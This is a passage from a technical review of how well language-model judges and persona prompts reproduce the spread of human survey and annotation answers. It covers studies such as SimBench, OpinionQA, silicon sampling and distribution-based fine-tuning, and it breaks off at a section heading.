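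The temperature-scaled figures overstate how well the method works, because Meister and colleagues chose each temperature to minimize the distance from the same answers they were testing on. Even so, scaling barely helped Llama, and on GlobalOpinionQA it raised Llama's distance from 0.455 to 0.491. A temperature that minimizes the distance should never raise it, since a temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Something probably went wrong with that fit, so the Llama row is weak evidence against scaling.

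Meister and colleagues call the difference between describing a distribution and producing answers from it the knowledge-to-simulation gap, and define it as

gap = (distance by sequence) / (distance by verbalized percentages) − 1.

For GPT-4 this gap is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or about 21%. Opus had the largest gap, at 44%, and GPT-3.5 the smallest, at 9%. A small gap doesn't mean a model did well, since GPT-3.5's was small because its written percentages were the worst of the five models', at 0.291. The formula also uses sequences in the numerator, which judges almost never produce. A judge's single verdict comes from its letter probabilities, and using those instead would raise GPT-4's gap to 140%.

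The study also had crowdworkers do the same task for the American questions and the books. Their estimates were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's written percentages on the same material. Meister and colleagues did not find this very reassuring. Americans are known to be poor at guessing what the other party thinks, and nobody would accept a survey made up of such guesses. The book ratings also somewhat overstate every forecaster's error, because each group had only about 18 ratings per book.

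*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) reports mostly similar results from a much larger comparison. The researchers ran eight methods on ten models with downloadable weights and collected 32 million simulated answers to four political surveys. Each prompt described one real respondent and asked the model to predict that person's answer. The researchers then averaged the predictions within groups, such as women or the residents of one state. Over the four surveys together, verbalized percentages came closest to the groups' real answers.

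The advantage of verbalized percentages over next-token probabilities varied. For the 2025 German election, whose results were very unlikely to be in the models' training data, verbalizing lowered the average distance by 0.296. Three methods that let the model write some text before answering did slightly better still. For the 2016 American presidential vote, verbalizing lowered the distance by only 0.028, which could be due to chance. Two models with a built-in reasoning mode did not consistently benefit from it.

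Ahnert and colleagues also reversed the order of the options and replaced their full wording with letters. Among the largest models, agreement on the top answer across these versions was 0.27 for next-token probabilities and 0.60 for verbalized percentages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Writing out percentages therefore reduces the effect of the layout, but much of it remains.

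### Why a narrow model can describe a wide spread

A model can write down a spread of answers even after reward training has concentrated it on its likeliest replies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) offer a simple explanation in *Verbalized Sampling*. A model asked for a joke about coffee will tend to tell the same joke every time. If it is asked for five jokes with a probability for each, it may also give the same reply every time, but that reply contains five jokes. Likewise, if human opinion on a question splits 40/30/20/10, a judge that writes those numbers on every request estimates the split perfectly, even though its replies never vary.

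Their clearest demonstration uses the names of US states. Models repeatedly asked to name a state keep answering California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead wrote out a probability for each state, its figures, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each name occurs in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text. The model had evidently retained these frequencies from pre-training through post-training and could report them when asked.

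This result is more encouraging for generating varied answers than for estimating opinion, because the percentages matched how often names appear in text. Estimating opinion requires knowing how common each view is among people, and those who write about a subject online are not a representative sample of those who would answer a question about it.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues built a prompting method on this idea, Verbalized Sampling, which asks for several replies together with their probabilities. When Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, wrote poems after DPO, ordinary prompts retained 24% of the base model's variety and Verbalized Sampling about 67%. Asking for probabilities may contribute little to this gain, however. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers and found it no better, and sometimes worse. On simple questions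 with many valid answers, 100 replies from GPT-4o reached 93% coverage with the plain request and 87% when the request also asked for probabilities. Listing the answers is trivial for a judge with four fixed options, so only the accuracy of the percentages matters.

The same paper proposes a further cause of the narrowing. In the RLHF formula, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that equally good answers seldom get equal rewards, because raters prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

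r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_base(y),

leaving out a noise term. Here r_true is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the raters' preference for text that the base model finds likely. Substituting this into the solution from the previous section, with β again as the training pressure, gives

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + αβ) · exp(β · r_true(y)).

Any positive α sharpens the base model's distribution, even among equally good answers. Suppose two such answers start at 60/40. With α = 0.5 and β = 10, the exponent is 6, which raises the odds from 1.5 to about 11.4. The split becomes 92/8 even if no rater thinks the first answer is better.

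Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings, in which both replies had the same correctness score. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the reply that was more likely under a base model, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. The preference looks real, but these values can't be used directly in the formula, because they were estimated from the average likelihood per token and a scale of helpfulness points, while the formula needs the likelihood of the whole reply and the reward model's scale. A conventional reply may also be more helpful than an equally correct but odd one, in which case part of α reflects merit rather than bias.

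*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's output can be either less or more varied than the data it should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Playing a respondent and estimating a population

The poll studies seemed to contradict one another. Santurkar and colleagues found an old base model closer to the public than its post-trained successor, while post-trained models took the top places on SimBench. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emulate or Estimate?* that such studies tested two different abilities. In emulation, the model answers many times, each time as a single respondent, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model states the population's percentages directly.

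They tested both abilities on 59 four-option economics questions from a Pew survey, using three base models and the post-trained version of each. The tests covered the public as a whole and six groups. For emulation, the base models continued an interview transcript that stopped just before the participant's reply, while the post-trained models were instructed to simulate a participant. Each model wrote 100 free-text answers per question without seeing the options, which removes the bias toward particular letters. Another language model then sorted the answers into Pew's categories. In a sample of 200, its choices matched those of a member of the research team 74% of the time, so the sorting added some noise.

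| Total variation distance | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were better at emulation in every comparison, and post-trained models were better at estimation in two of the three pairs. The post-trained models' sampled answers scored worse than a uniform guess, which scores 0.271, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. The post-trained models' replies to the same question also shared 8 to 14 times as much wording as the base models' replies.

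Two results here suggest that base models don't do well merely by giving flat answers, although their own emulation scores are hardly better than the uniform guess. Their average Wasserstein distances, where lower is better, were between 0.415 and 0.457, compared with 0.582 for a uniform guess. Groups that were far apart in the survey also tended to be far apart in the base models' answers, which could not happen if the answers were flat.

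In their sampled answers, post-trained models made those differences between groups about twice as large as they really were, while base models made them about 70% as large. A developer who simulates a panel by giving a chatbot different identities could therefore get plenty of disagreement overall but the wrong amount between groups.

The distinction between emulation and estimation explains much of the conflict in the earlier work. Letter probabilities measure something close to emulation, which post-trained models do poorly. SimBench tested estimation, because it used the percentages that models wrote. But the distinction doesn't explain why post-training still lowered SimBench scores on the most divisive questions. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only three pairs of models on one topic, and nobody outside the companies that build the strongest models can repeat the comparison on them,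 because their base versions are not public.

They did test one stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on estimation alone. Its distance was 0.142, about half that of a uniform guess, and it did better than a uniform guess for every group. The size of the improvement varied a great deal. For people who call themselves very liberal, the distance fell from 0.343 with a uniform guess to 0.119 with the model's percentages, a reduction of about two-thirds. For the very conservative, it fell from 0.235 to 0.174, a reduction of about a quarter.

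### When the percentages contradict the verdict

A model may write that 45% of people would choose B and 30% would choose A, but it often doesn't choose B when it answers as one of those people. Liu and colleagues told three models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical person from a given country, then asked the same models for that country's percentages. The top answers from the two methods differed on 37% of the questions.

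Liu and colleagues compared the top answer from the models' own choices with the top answer from their written percentages. They scored each by how close it came on the scale to people's most common answer, with 1 for an exact match. Both averaged 0.79 across the three models. Verbalized distributions score better on distance because they have a better shape, not because they identify the most common answer more often.

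The written percentages are also too spread out, though their error is smaller than that of the letter probabilities, which are too concentrated. Across six models and the three datasets from Meister and colleagues, average normalized entropy was 0.75 for people, 0.85 for written percentages and 0.32 for letter probabilities. A developer who took the written percentages at face value would slightly overestimate how much people disagree.

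Liu and colleagues regard the mismatch in top answers as a defect, since a distribution that contradicts a model's own answers does not describe how the model will behave. They therefore mix the two:

mixture = w · (letter probabilities) + (1 − w) · (written percentages).

They fit one weight w for each model and dataset, keeping the mixture close to the written percentages but penalizing it whenever its top answer differs from the model's own top answer. On average, this raised the share of questions on which the two top answers agree from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the total variation distance from people's answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338.

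A made-up case shows where the extra error comes from. Suppose people split 30/45/15/10 across four answers and the model writes exactly those percentages, but its letter probabilities are 90/8/2/0. Giving the letter probabilities a weight of 0.2 produces a mixture of 42/38/12/8. The top answer is now the model's verdict instead of the one people chose most often, and the distance from the human distribution rises from zero to 0.12.

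Liu and colleagues consider the trade worthwhile because they give a point of agreement with the model's own answers the same weight as a point of distance from people's answers. This weighting is a choice rather than a finding. An audit of a deployed model's behavior aims to match the model's verdicts, and the letter probabilities already do that. When the model stands in for a human panel, matching its verdicts has no value of its own, and the unmixed percentages are closer to the panel's answers.

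Mixing increased the distance from people's answers, even though the mixture's average entropy of 0.73 almost exactly matches the human figure. The entropy matches because the mixture averages a distribution that is too flat with one that is too concentrated. Selecting by entropy alone would therefore have favored the less accurate distribution.

### The spread in a judge's own scores

The probabilities a judge assigns to each letter or score can still be useful when the aim is to reach a better verdict rather than to describe a population's opinions. Suppose a judge scores two replies from 1 to 9. For the first, it puts 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on 8. For the second, it puts 90% on 7 and 10% on 6. The replies tie if each gets its most likely score, which is 7, but their average scores are 7.4 and 6.9.

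*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using the average of a judge's score distribution with using its most likely score, across four models and two benchmarks of human preferences. The average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored replies one at a time without giving an explanation, using the average raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 88%. Much of the gain came from the 17% of pairs in which both replies had the same most likely score. The average was 72% accurate on those pairs, where calling a tie earns half a point.

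This shows that the probabilities contain slight preferences that the verdict leaves out, but not that they reflect human disagreement. One benchmark records only a single preferred reply for each pair, and on the other Wang and colleagues calculated accuracy only for the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which the human judges were unanimous. They also measured squared error on all 1,814 pairs against the average of the human votes, and GPT-4o's error fell from 0.145 to 0.097. But most of those pairs were unanimous, so the improvement could have come mainly from them.

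The shape of a score distribution can also mislead, because separate peaks can look like groups of raters with different standards. On a scale of 1 to 99, the probabilities had many peaks, but most came from a bias toward round numbers. In one test, GPT-4o gave an average probability of 3.6% to each multiple of five and 0.2% to each adjacent number.

Asking the judge to explain itself before scoring narrowed the spread of its scores. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039. For most judges that gave scores, dropping the explanation improved accuracy, provided the researchers used the average score. By contrast, Ni and colleagues found that chat models predicted split ratings better after reasoning in writing. The results probably differ because an explanation that leads to a single score has to settle on a conclusion, which leaves little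 doubt by the time the model writes the score, whereas one that leads to a percentage can consider several kinds of people without choosing among them.

### A forecast about people

A verbalized distribution is best understood as a forecast of how a stated population would answer, so its error can be measured against people's real answers. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested such forecasts with, in effect, a harder version of the coin test. He gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra descriptions of 500 imaginary three-sided dice and had it predict the results of 100 rolls of each. Some descriptions gave no information about how the die was weighted, some gave hints, and some gave almost complete information. He also asked the model for a confidence rating from 0 to 100.

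| Description of the die | Total variation distance | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.27 | 90.9 |
| Weak hint | 0.27 | 0.4 |
| Direction of the weighting | 0.17 | 59.1 |
| Nearly full information | 0.004 | 14.8 |

The model's forecasts were almost perfect when it had good information, so it can write down a distribution when it has one. Its confidence ratings did not indicate its error, because they were highest when it was given no information and low when its forecasts were nearly exact.

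When the description gave no information, the model predicted equal shares. An even split in the written percentages can therefore still reflect either the model's uncertainty or a prediction that people disagree, and the confidence rating does not help distinguish the two.

The forecasts were mediocre on real disagreement. Lail had the same model predict how 100 people had labeled each of 3,113 sentence pairs in ChaosNLI. Two random halves of the hundred differ by about 0.08 in total variation distance through chance alone. The model's predictions were off by about 0.24, three times as much, while its stated confidence averaged above 90. RoBERTa, a 2019 model, was about as far off on items from the same collection. Unlike the newer model, RoBERTa had training data for the task, and the two studies may not have used the same items, but this kind of forecast evidently is still difficult seven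 years later.

A mediocre forecast can still be useful if the developer gives it the right weight. Lail fitted a statistical model that treats each forecast as a number of imaginary human labels and then adds the real ones. On ChaosNLI, a forecast was worth about five labels. Suppose the forecast for a yes-or-no question is 70% yes, and four of ten real raters say yes. The forecast counts as 3.5 yes votes out of 5, and adding the real votes gives 7.5 out of 15, or 50%. With 100 real raters, the forecast would hardly change the estimate. The figure of five comes from one model on one kind of item, so a developer would have to estimate it again for another task.

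Lail also used the combined estimates to decide which items to send to more raters. Choosing the items with the most evenly spread estimates removed 8.2 units of error, while choosing the items the statistical model had the least information about removed 15.0 for the same number of labels. An item already known to split raters 50/50 doesn't need more of them, because further answers will only confirm the split. Simply picking the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so a developer may not need the statistical model.

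This forecast cannot be recovered from an ordinary verdict, so a developer has to request it separately, naming the population. The developer also has to check a sample of the results against answers from real people and store the percentages alongside the verdict. If the task calls for individual votes, Meister and colleagues suggest drawing them with an ordinary random number generator, which is not biased toward particular numbers.

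## Asking a model to judge as a member of a group

A developer who needs the answers of a whole population can also assemble them from the answers of its parts. The prompt tells the model to answer as a member of a named group, or as a person whose age, race and politics it describes. This is called persona steering. The developer repeats it for every group, weights each group's answers by its share of the population and adds them up:

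P(k) = Σ w(g) · P(k | g), summed over the groups g,

where P(k | g) is the share of group g that chooses option k, and w(g) is the group's share of the population.

Unless errors cancel out, the combined distribution is right only if each group's distribution is right, including the disagreement within the group, and the weights match each group's share of the population.

Suppose the population that rates the invented comment 40/30/20/10, from "not offensive" to "very offensive", consists of two groups of equal size.

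| | Not offensive | Slightly | Fairly | Very offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| Second group | 20% | 25% | 35% | 20% |
| Real total | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Total if the model gives only each group's most common answer | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The simulated population has two camps with nobody between them. Its total variation distance from the real population is 0.40, twice that of a uniform guess, even though the model correctly identifies each group's most common answer and the group weights are exact.

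Wrong weights cause a smaller error here. If the developer counted the first group as 80% of the population instead of 50% but had both distributions right, the total would be 52/33/11/4, a distance of 0.15 from the correct total. With two groups, this distance is always the error in the weight (0.3) times the distance between the groups (0.5), so wrong weights cause little error when the groups answer similarly.

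On a yes-or-no question, the total can be correct even when the model exaggerates agreement within each group. If 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group say yes, the total is 50%, and it stays at 50% if the model has everyone in the first group say yes and everyone in the second say no. But if the first group is 70% of the population, the real total is 54% and the simulated total is 70%, which is the first group's share of the population.

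The Reddit comment from the start of the report is a real but tiny example. Of the four men who rated it, two chose B and two chose C. Of the four women, two chose A, one chose C and one chose E. When Occhipinti and colleagues told the Llama model it was a man, it spread its answers fairly well, with 46% on B and 28% on C. When told it was a woman, it put 84% on A. The average of these two distributions is about 0.35 away from the distribution of all eight raters' answers. That is closer than the model without a persona, at 0.55, but farther than a uniform guess, at 0.28.

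### Silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) popularized the idea with an early success, *Out of One, Many*, which used GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. They turned the answers of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, into short first-person descriptions of each participant's race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other traits. They then measured the probability that GPT-3 would complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name, a method they called silicon sampling. Because the survey was nationally representative, the simulated sample already had roughly the right mix of people.

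| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

When Argyle and colleagues counted any probability above 50% as a vote, GPT-3's simulated vote matched the person's own in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the year. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it did not include the 2020 election result. In another experiment, they gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's survey answers and had it produce the twelfth. The associations between answers were about as strong as in the human data.

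These were good results for a model of that age, but voting is an easy test of the method. The descriptions included the person's party, and strong partisans rarely disagree about whom to vote for, so reducing each profile to a single answer loses very little. GPT-3's answers matched people's votes 97% of the time for strong partisans and 53% to 62% of the time for people who lean toward neither party. The high agreement therefore comes from groups with little internal disagreement to reproduce. The lower figure doesn't prove that GPT-3 had the independents' vote shares wrong, because nobody can reliably guess individual votes in an evenly split group.

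A year later, Santurkar and colleagues found less encouraging results. They steered the OpinionQA models toward 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, using three kinds of prompt: a survey answer that revealed the group, a short biography, and an instruction to pretend to be a member. All but one of the models came somewhat closer to the groups' opinions. But they usually improved by about the same amount for every group, so the groups they matched worst without steering were still the worst matched with it. The gains are also somewhat inflated, because for each question the researchers used whichever prompt brought the model closest to the real answers, which a developer without those answers could not do.

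### Adding real answers to the persona

Few-shot steering gives the model real data about the group as well as its name. Meister and colleagues tested a version whose prompt included the group's actual percentages on five similar questions. They chose questions whose answers differed, to make it harder for the model to copy one of them. The table gives the total variation distance between the percentages the models wrote out and each group's real answers.

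| Questions and model | No group named | Persona | Persona and five examples | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, Opus | 0.452 | 0.238 | 0.146 | 0.381 |
| OpinionQA, GPT-4 | 0.400 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.381 |
| OpinionQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.396 | 0.226 | 0.211 | 0.381 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Opus | – | 0.275 | 0.208 | 0.486 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, GPT-4 | – | 0.319 | 0.237 | 0.486 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Llama 3 70B | – | 0.327 | 0.234 | 0.486 |
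| Interest in books, Opus | 0.210 | 0.285 | 0.207 | 0.223 |
| Interest in books, GPT-4 | 0.230 | 0.248 | 0.208 | 0.223 |
| Interest in books, Llama 3 70B | 0.237 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.223 |

Naming the group roughly halved the distance on political questions, but on books it made all three models worse than they had been with no group named, and worse than a uniform guess. The likely reason is stereotyping. Averaged over the five models in the study, a simulated Democrat had a 13% chance of being "very unlikely" to read a given book, compared with 33% for real Democrats, and a 25% chance of being "very likely" to, compared with 12%. Human guessers also overestimated Democrats' interest, but by less.

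The five examples reduced the distance in every row, by 0.002 to 0.093. Part of this gain may have little to do with the group, because five real distributions of book ratings also show the model that most people don't want to read most books, regardless of how they vote. Few-shot steering also requires survey data from the group on related questions, so a developer who uses it has already done some of the work that the simulation was supposed to save.

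### Profiles on judging tasks

The evidence for personas is weaker when a model has to rate particular texts, as a judge does. Occhipinti and colleagues used 43,402 ratings from 971 annotators, who had rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the intimacy of tweets and the politeness of work emails. They tested 12 models with downloadable weights and between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Eleven were tested in both a base and a post-trained version and one only in a post-trained version, which made 23 in total. Each rated every text without a profile and then with a line such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White." The profiles named one or two of four traits: gender, age, race and education. The researchers took the probabilities each model gave to the five answer letters and calculated the alignment score against the ratings of the people who fit the profile.

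Without a profile, the judges aligned more closely with White annotators than with Black annotators, by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for post-trained ones. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about 19% of the probability one step further from the annotators' ratings. When the three tasks were pooled, every model was also closest to college-educated annotators, while gender made almost no difference. On offensiveness alone, the racial gap for post-trained models was smaller, at 0.023, and nine of the twelve were closest to annotators with no more than a high-school education.

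Adding a profile helped ten of the eleven base models, by 0.014 on average. Among the twelve post-trained models, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged, and the average effect was roughly zero. Profiles brought post-trained judges closer to White annotators and to men, but further from women and from Asian and Black annotators. The loss was largest for Black annotators, whom post-trained judges matched less well when told to rate comments as a Black person than when given no profile, by 0.033 overall and 0.074 on offensiveness. The loss on offensiveness was 0.087 for Black women. Larger models matched annotators better without a profile, but adding one did not help them more than it helped smaller models.

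Flat answers distorted the comparisons between groups in the opinion surveys and could distort these results too, so Occhipinti and colleagues ran two checks. They recalculated the gaps between groups using one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, so that groups with more annotators no longer had more spread-out ratings to match. They also counted how often the model's top answer was the group's most common one. Much of the base models' closer agreement with White and college-educated annotators disappeared under these checks, but the post-trained models' closer agreement with White annotators remained in both. The base models' gain from profiles also remained in both, rising from 0.014 to 0.032 on the second measure, and the loss for Black annotators remained.

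The gains for majority groups are less robust to changes in the prompt. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the model states its own background, profiles made post-trained judges worse for all sixteen groups, including White annotators and men. Base models still improved with profiles for every group.

The study is also weaker evidence about disagreement inside groups than its use of full distributions suggests, because many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator. A single rating has no spread, and the prediction that scores best against it on average is a single answer. On the invented comment, a judge that gave the exact population shares would have an expected Wasserstein distance of 1.08 from one random rater, and a judge that always answered "slightly offensive" would do better, at 0.80. For groups with so few annotators per text, the scores mostly show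 whether the judge's predicted ratings fall in the right part of the scale.

### Exaggerated and invented differences

The direction of the ratings explains why the profiles failed. Occhipinti and colleagues converted the five options to numbers from 0 to 1 and measured how far each profile moved the model's average rating. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did. The Black profile raised post-trained judges' ratings by 0.080, about 50% more than the difference among human annotators.

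This comparison doesn't account for the judge's starting point. A judge that already rates comments too harshly should move by less than 0.052, and one that rates them too leniently should move by more. The difference between two profiles avoids this problem because the starting point cancels out. The table shows these differences, calculated from the published averages.

| Difference in average rating | People | Base models | Post-trained models |
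|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |
| Politeness, women minus men | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |

Post-trained models do exaggerate the racial difference on offensiveness by 50%, while base models get it almost exactly right. Post-trained models also show a difference between men and women on offensiveness where people show practically none. They are close to the real racial difference on intimacy, but both kinds of model reverse the racial difference on politeness. Exaggeration is therefore only one of the errors. It also appeared when post-trained chatbots answered economics questions as members of different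 groups and made the differences between groups about twice as large as they were.

Most of the change in alignment came from profiles raising or lowering the judges' ratings, not from knowledge of the group. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a judge's ratings, the more alignment fell (correlation −0.93). On politeness, the correlation was positive (0.75) because the judges had been rating emails as much less polite than people did, and nearly any increase helped. Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed. A developer who saw alignment improve on politeness could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the personas worked.

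These results all come from the probabilities that models assign to answer letters, the method on which post-trained models do worst. The test did not include the strongest commercial models.

### Which groups are hardest

Hu and colleagues measured the same ability in SimBench by having models write percentages, a format that suits post-trained models better. Five of the strongest models on the benchmark predicted how the general public, and then a single group, would answer the same questions from five large surveys. All five scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower on the groups than on the general public.

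| Trait that defines the group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ widely, and they consider these losses a likely upper bound. Their choice of questions probably also affects the ranking. Answers to many survey questions differ more by how often people pray than by gender, so a model that stays too close to the national average has larger losses for the devout than for women.

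Meister and colleagues found that personas help on political questions: naming Democrats brings a model's answers closer to those of Democrats. SimBench is consistent with this, but shows that the model is still less accurate for a group than for the public as a whole. Combining group forecasts is therefore better than making a single forecast for the population only if the errors in the group forecasts largely cancel.

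Neither study provides much evidence about narrow groups. Hu and colleagues defined groups by one trait at a time, and Occhipinti and colleagues by at most two, because finer groups contained too few people for a reliable comparison.

### Life stories, stated standards and past ratings

A more detailed description could help because, as the formula implies, people who fit a more precise description disagree less. If every simulated rater were a distinct individual, each could give a single firm answer and the combined answers would still have the right spread, provided that each answer was right.

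Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, prompted a model with life stories instead of lists of traits. They asked a base model to "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 first-person replies. In one, a narrator in their 60s remembers going to school hungry in the backwoods. They then asked each simulated narrator demographic questions, matched the stories to real survey respondents with similar traits, and asked the survey questions in prompts that began with the matched stories. They consider post-trained models unsuitable because these write short, evasive stories and give only positive and helpful answers.

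The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers in three Pew surveys, with six to eight questions from each. The last row compares two random halves of the human sample.

| Model and description | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B, matched life story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
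| Mixtral 8x22B, short biography | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, matched life story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

Life stories did better than the short biography in four of the six comparisons and clearly worse in the other two. When the model instead wrote a story to fit a given set of traits, Mixtral did better on two surveys but Llama did worse on two. Moon and colleagues' headline improvement of up to 18% is for well-matched stories over randomly matched ones. Llama improved by 3% to 10% over the better of two demographic prompts. Its distance from the human answers was still three to four times the distance between the two halves of the human sample, and it was larger for people over 65 (0.303) than for those under 50 (0.200). *Anamnesis* (2026) turns the method into an open-source platform that selects stories to match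 a target population. This matches the population's makeup but does not establish whether each simulated person's answers are right.

According to Occhipinti and colleagues, two 2025 papers, *Beyond Demographics* and *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, found that a rater's earlier ratings or values predict new ratings better than demographic labels do.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could predict an expert's scores better after seeing some of that expert's past ratings. They used nine experts who had scored business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size. With no information about the expert, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave exactly the expert's score 16% of the time on average. Adding a few of the expert's own ratings to the prompt raised this to 27%. Accuracy improved for all nine experts,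 but it rose from 23% to 44% for one and only from 15% to 19% for another.

The experts' stated standards were less useful. Lin and colleagues also had the experts describe how they assign scores, and added each description to that expert's background when they edited the model's internal parameters to imitate the expert. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for one. Perhaps the experts could not put their real standards into words, or reconstructed them when they filled in the questionnaire after scoring. The editing method may also handle long descriptions badly, so putting stated criteria in a prompt might still help.

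An accuracy of 27% is still low, and the experiment did not compare the disagreements among the simulated experts with those among the real ones. The method also requires past ratings from real people, so a developer could use it to extend a panel's judgments to new texts, but not to predict the judgments of a group they have never recruited.

### The best case for simulation

Amin and colleagues defend simulation by asking what a developer would otherwise do. The usual alternative is a small and therefore unreliable panel. If a share p of the group would call a comment toxic, n randomly chosen members estimate that share with an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. A model's estimate has an error of its own, made up of its squared bias and its variance. The model is therefore the better choice whenever

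bias² + variance < p(1 − p)/n.

Suppose that 40% of the group would call a comment toxic and that the model's estimate of this share is typically off by 20 percentage points. The model's squared error is then 0.04. The expected squared error of a panel of n randomly chosen group members is 0.24/n, so the model is about as accurate as a panel of six. A model can therefore be fairly inaccurate and still estimate the share better than the panels that developers actually hire. A large enough panel is still more accurate than the model, because adding raters shrinks the panel's error, while asking the model again barely reduces its bias.

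The models beat human guessers who consistently underestimated how many members of a group would find a comment toxic, and who did even worse when the group was not their own. Amin and colleagues think that such guessers picture the wrong people and then project their own norms onto them, and that these two errors reinforce each other.

This defense supports asking a model to estimate a group's opinions, but not asking it to answer as a member of the group, because the models in that experiment only stated percentages. A developer can use such percentages in the formula for the total, which then doesn't depend on how much a chatbot's answers vary. If real distributions from the group exist, the prompt can include a few of them.

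The models' errors grow as the group becomes more specific, which is discouraging for the more ambitious hope of reaching people whom researchers struggle to recruit. Moon and colleagues likewise found fewer good matches among their life stories for minority groups. They present simulated respondents as a new tool for use alongside human studies, much as Argyle and colleagues had recommended silicon samples for trying out questions before paying for a survey. One of their experiments cost $29. The survey that follows will reveal any errors in such a pilot, but no later step corrects a judge's label. Amin and colleagues also exclude cases in which people's participation matters in itself, such as a panel meant to give community members a say in the rules that apply to them.

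## Training models to match human answer distributions

Unlike prompts and personas, training changes the model itself. A developer can train it on people's answers to many questions, but whether it learns the spread of those answers depends largely on the training target. The target can be the most common answer to each question or the share of people who gave each answer.

### From a majority label to a distribution

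Suppose 60% of people answer A and 40% answer B, and the model gives A a probability of q. Conventional training keeps only the majority label, A, and applies a penalty of −ln q. This penalty reaches zero only at q = 1, so training pushes the model toward a 100/0 split.

To train on the whole distribution, the developer weights the penalty for each answer by its human share:

cross-entropy(P, Q) = −Σ P(k) ln Q(k), summed over the options k.

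Pre-training uses the same cross-entropy penalty, which on this item is lowest when the model gives the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. Here the developer measures the share of each answer in a stated population, whereas in pre-training the shares come from whatever people happened to write online. Many papers use the KL divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the human answers. That entropy doesn't depend on the model, so the same predictions minimize both losses.

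A developer can get nearly the same effect by copying the question 100 times and labeling 60 copies A and 40 copies B. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compared these targets on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and those of 22 American groups, on questions the model had not seen in training.

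| Training target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Majority label | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 labeled copies | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 labeled copies | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Human shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |

All the versions were trained on the same surveys, but training on majority labels produced only a small part of the gain on OpinionQA. A model trained on majority labels may still spread its answers on a new question. That spread reflects uncertainty about which option is most popular and need not resemble the disagreement among people.

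### Fine-tuning on surveys

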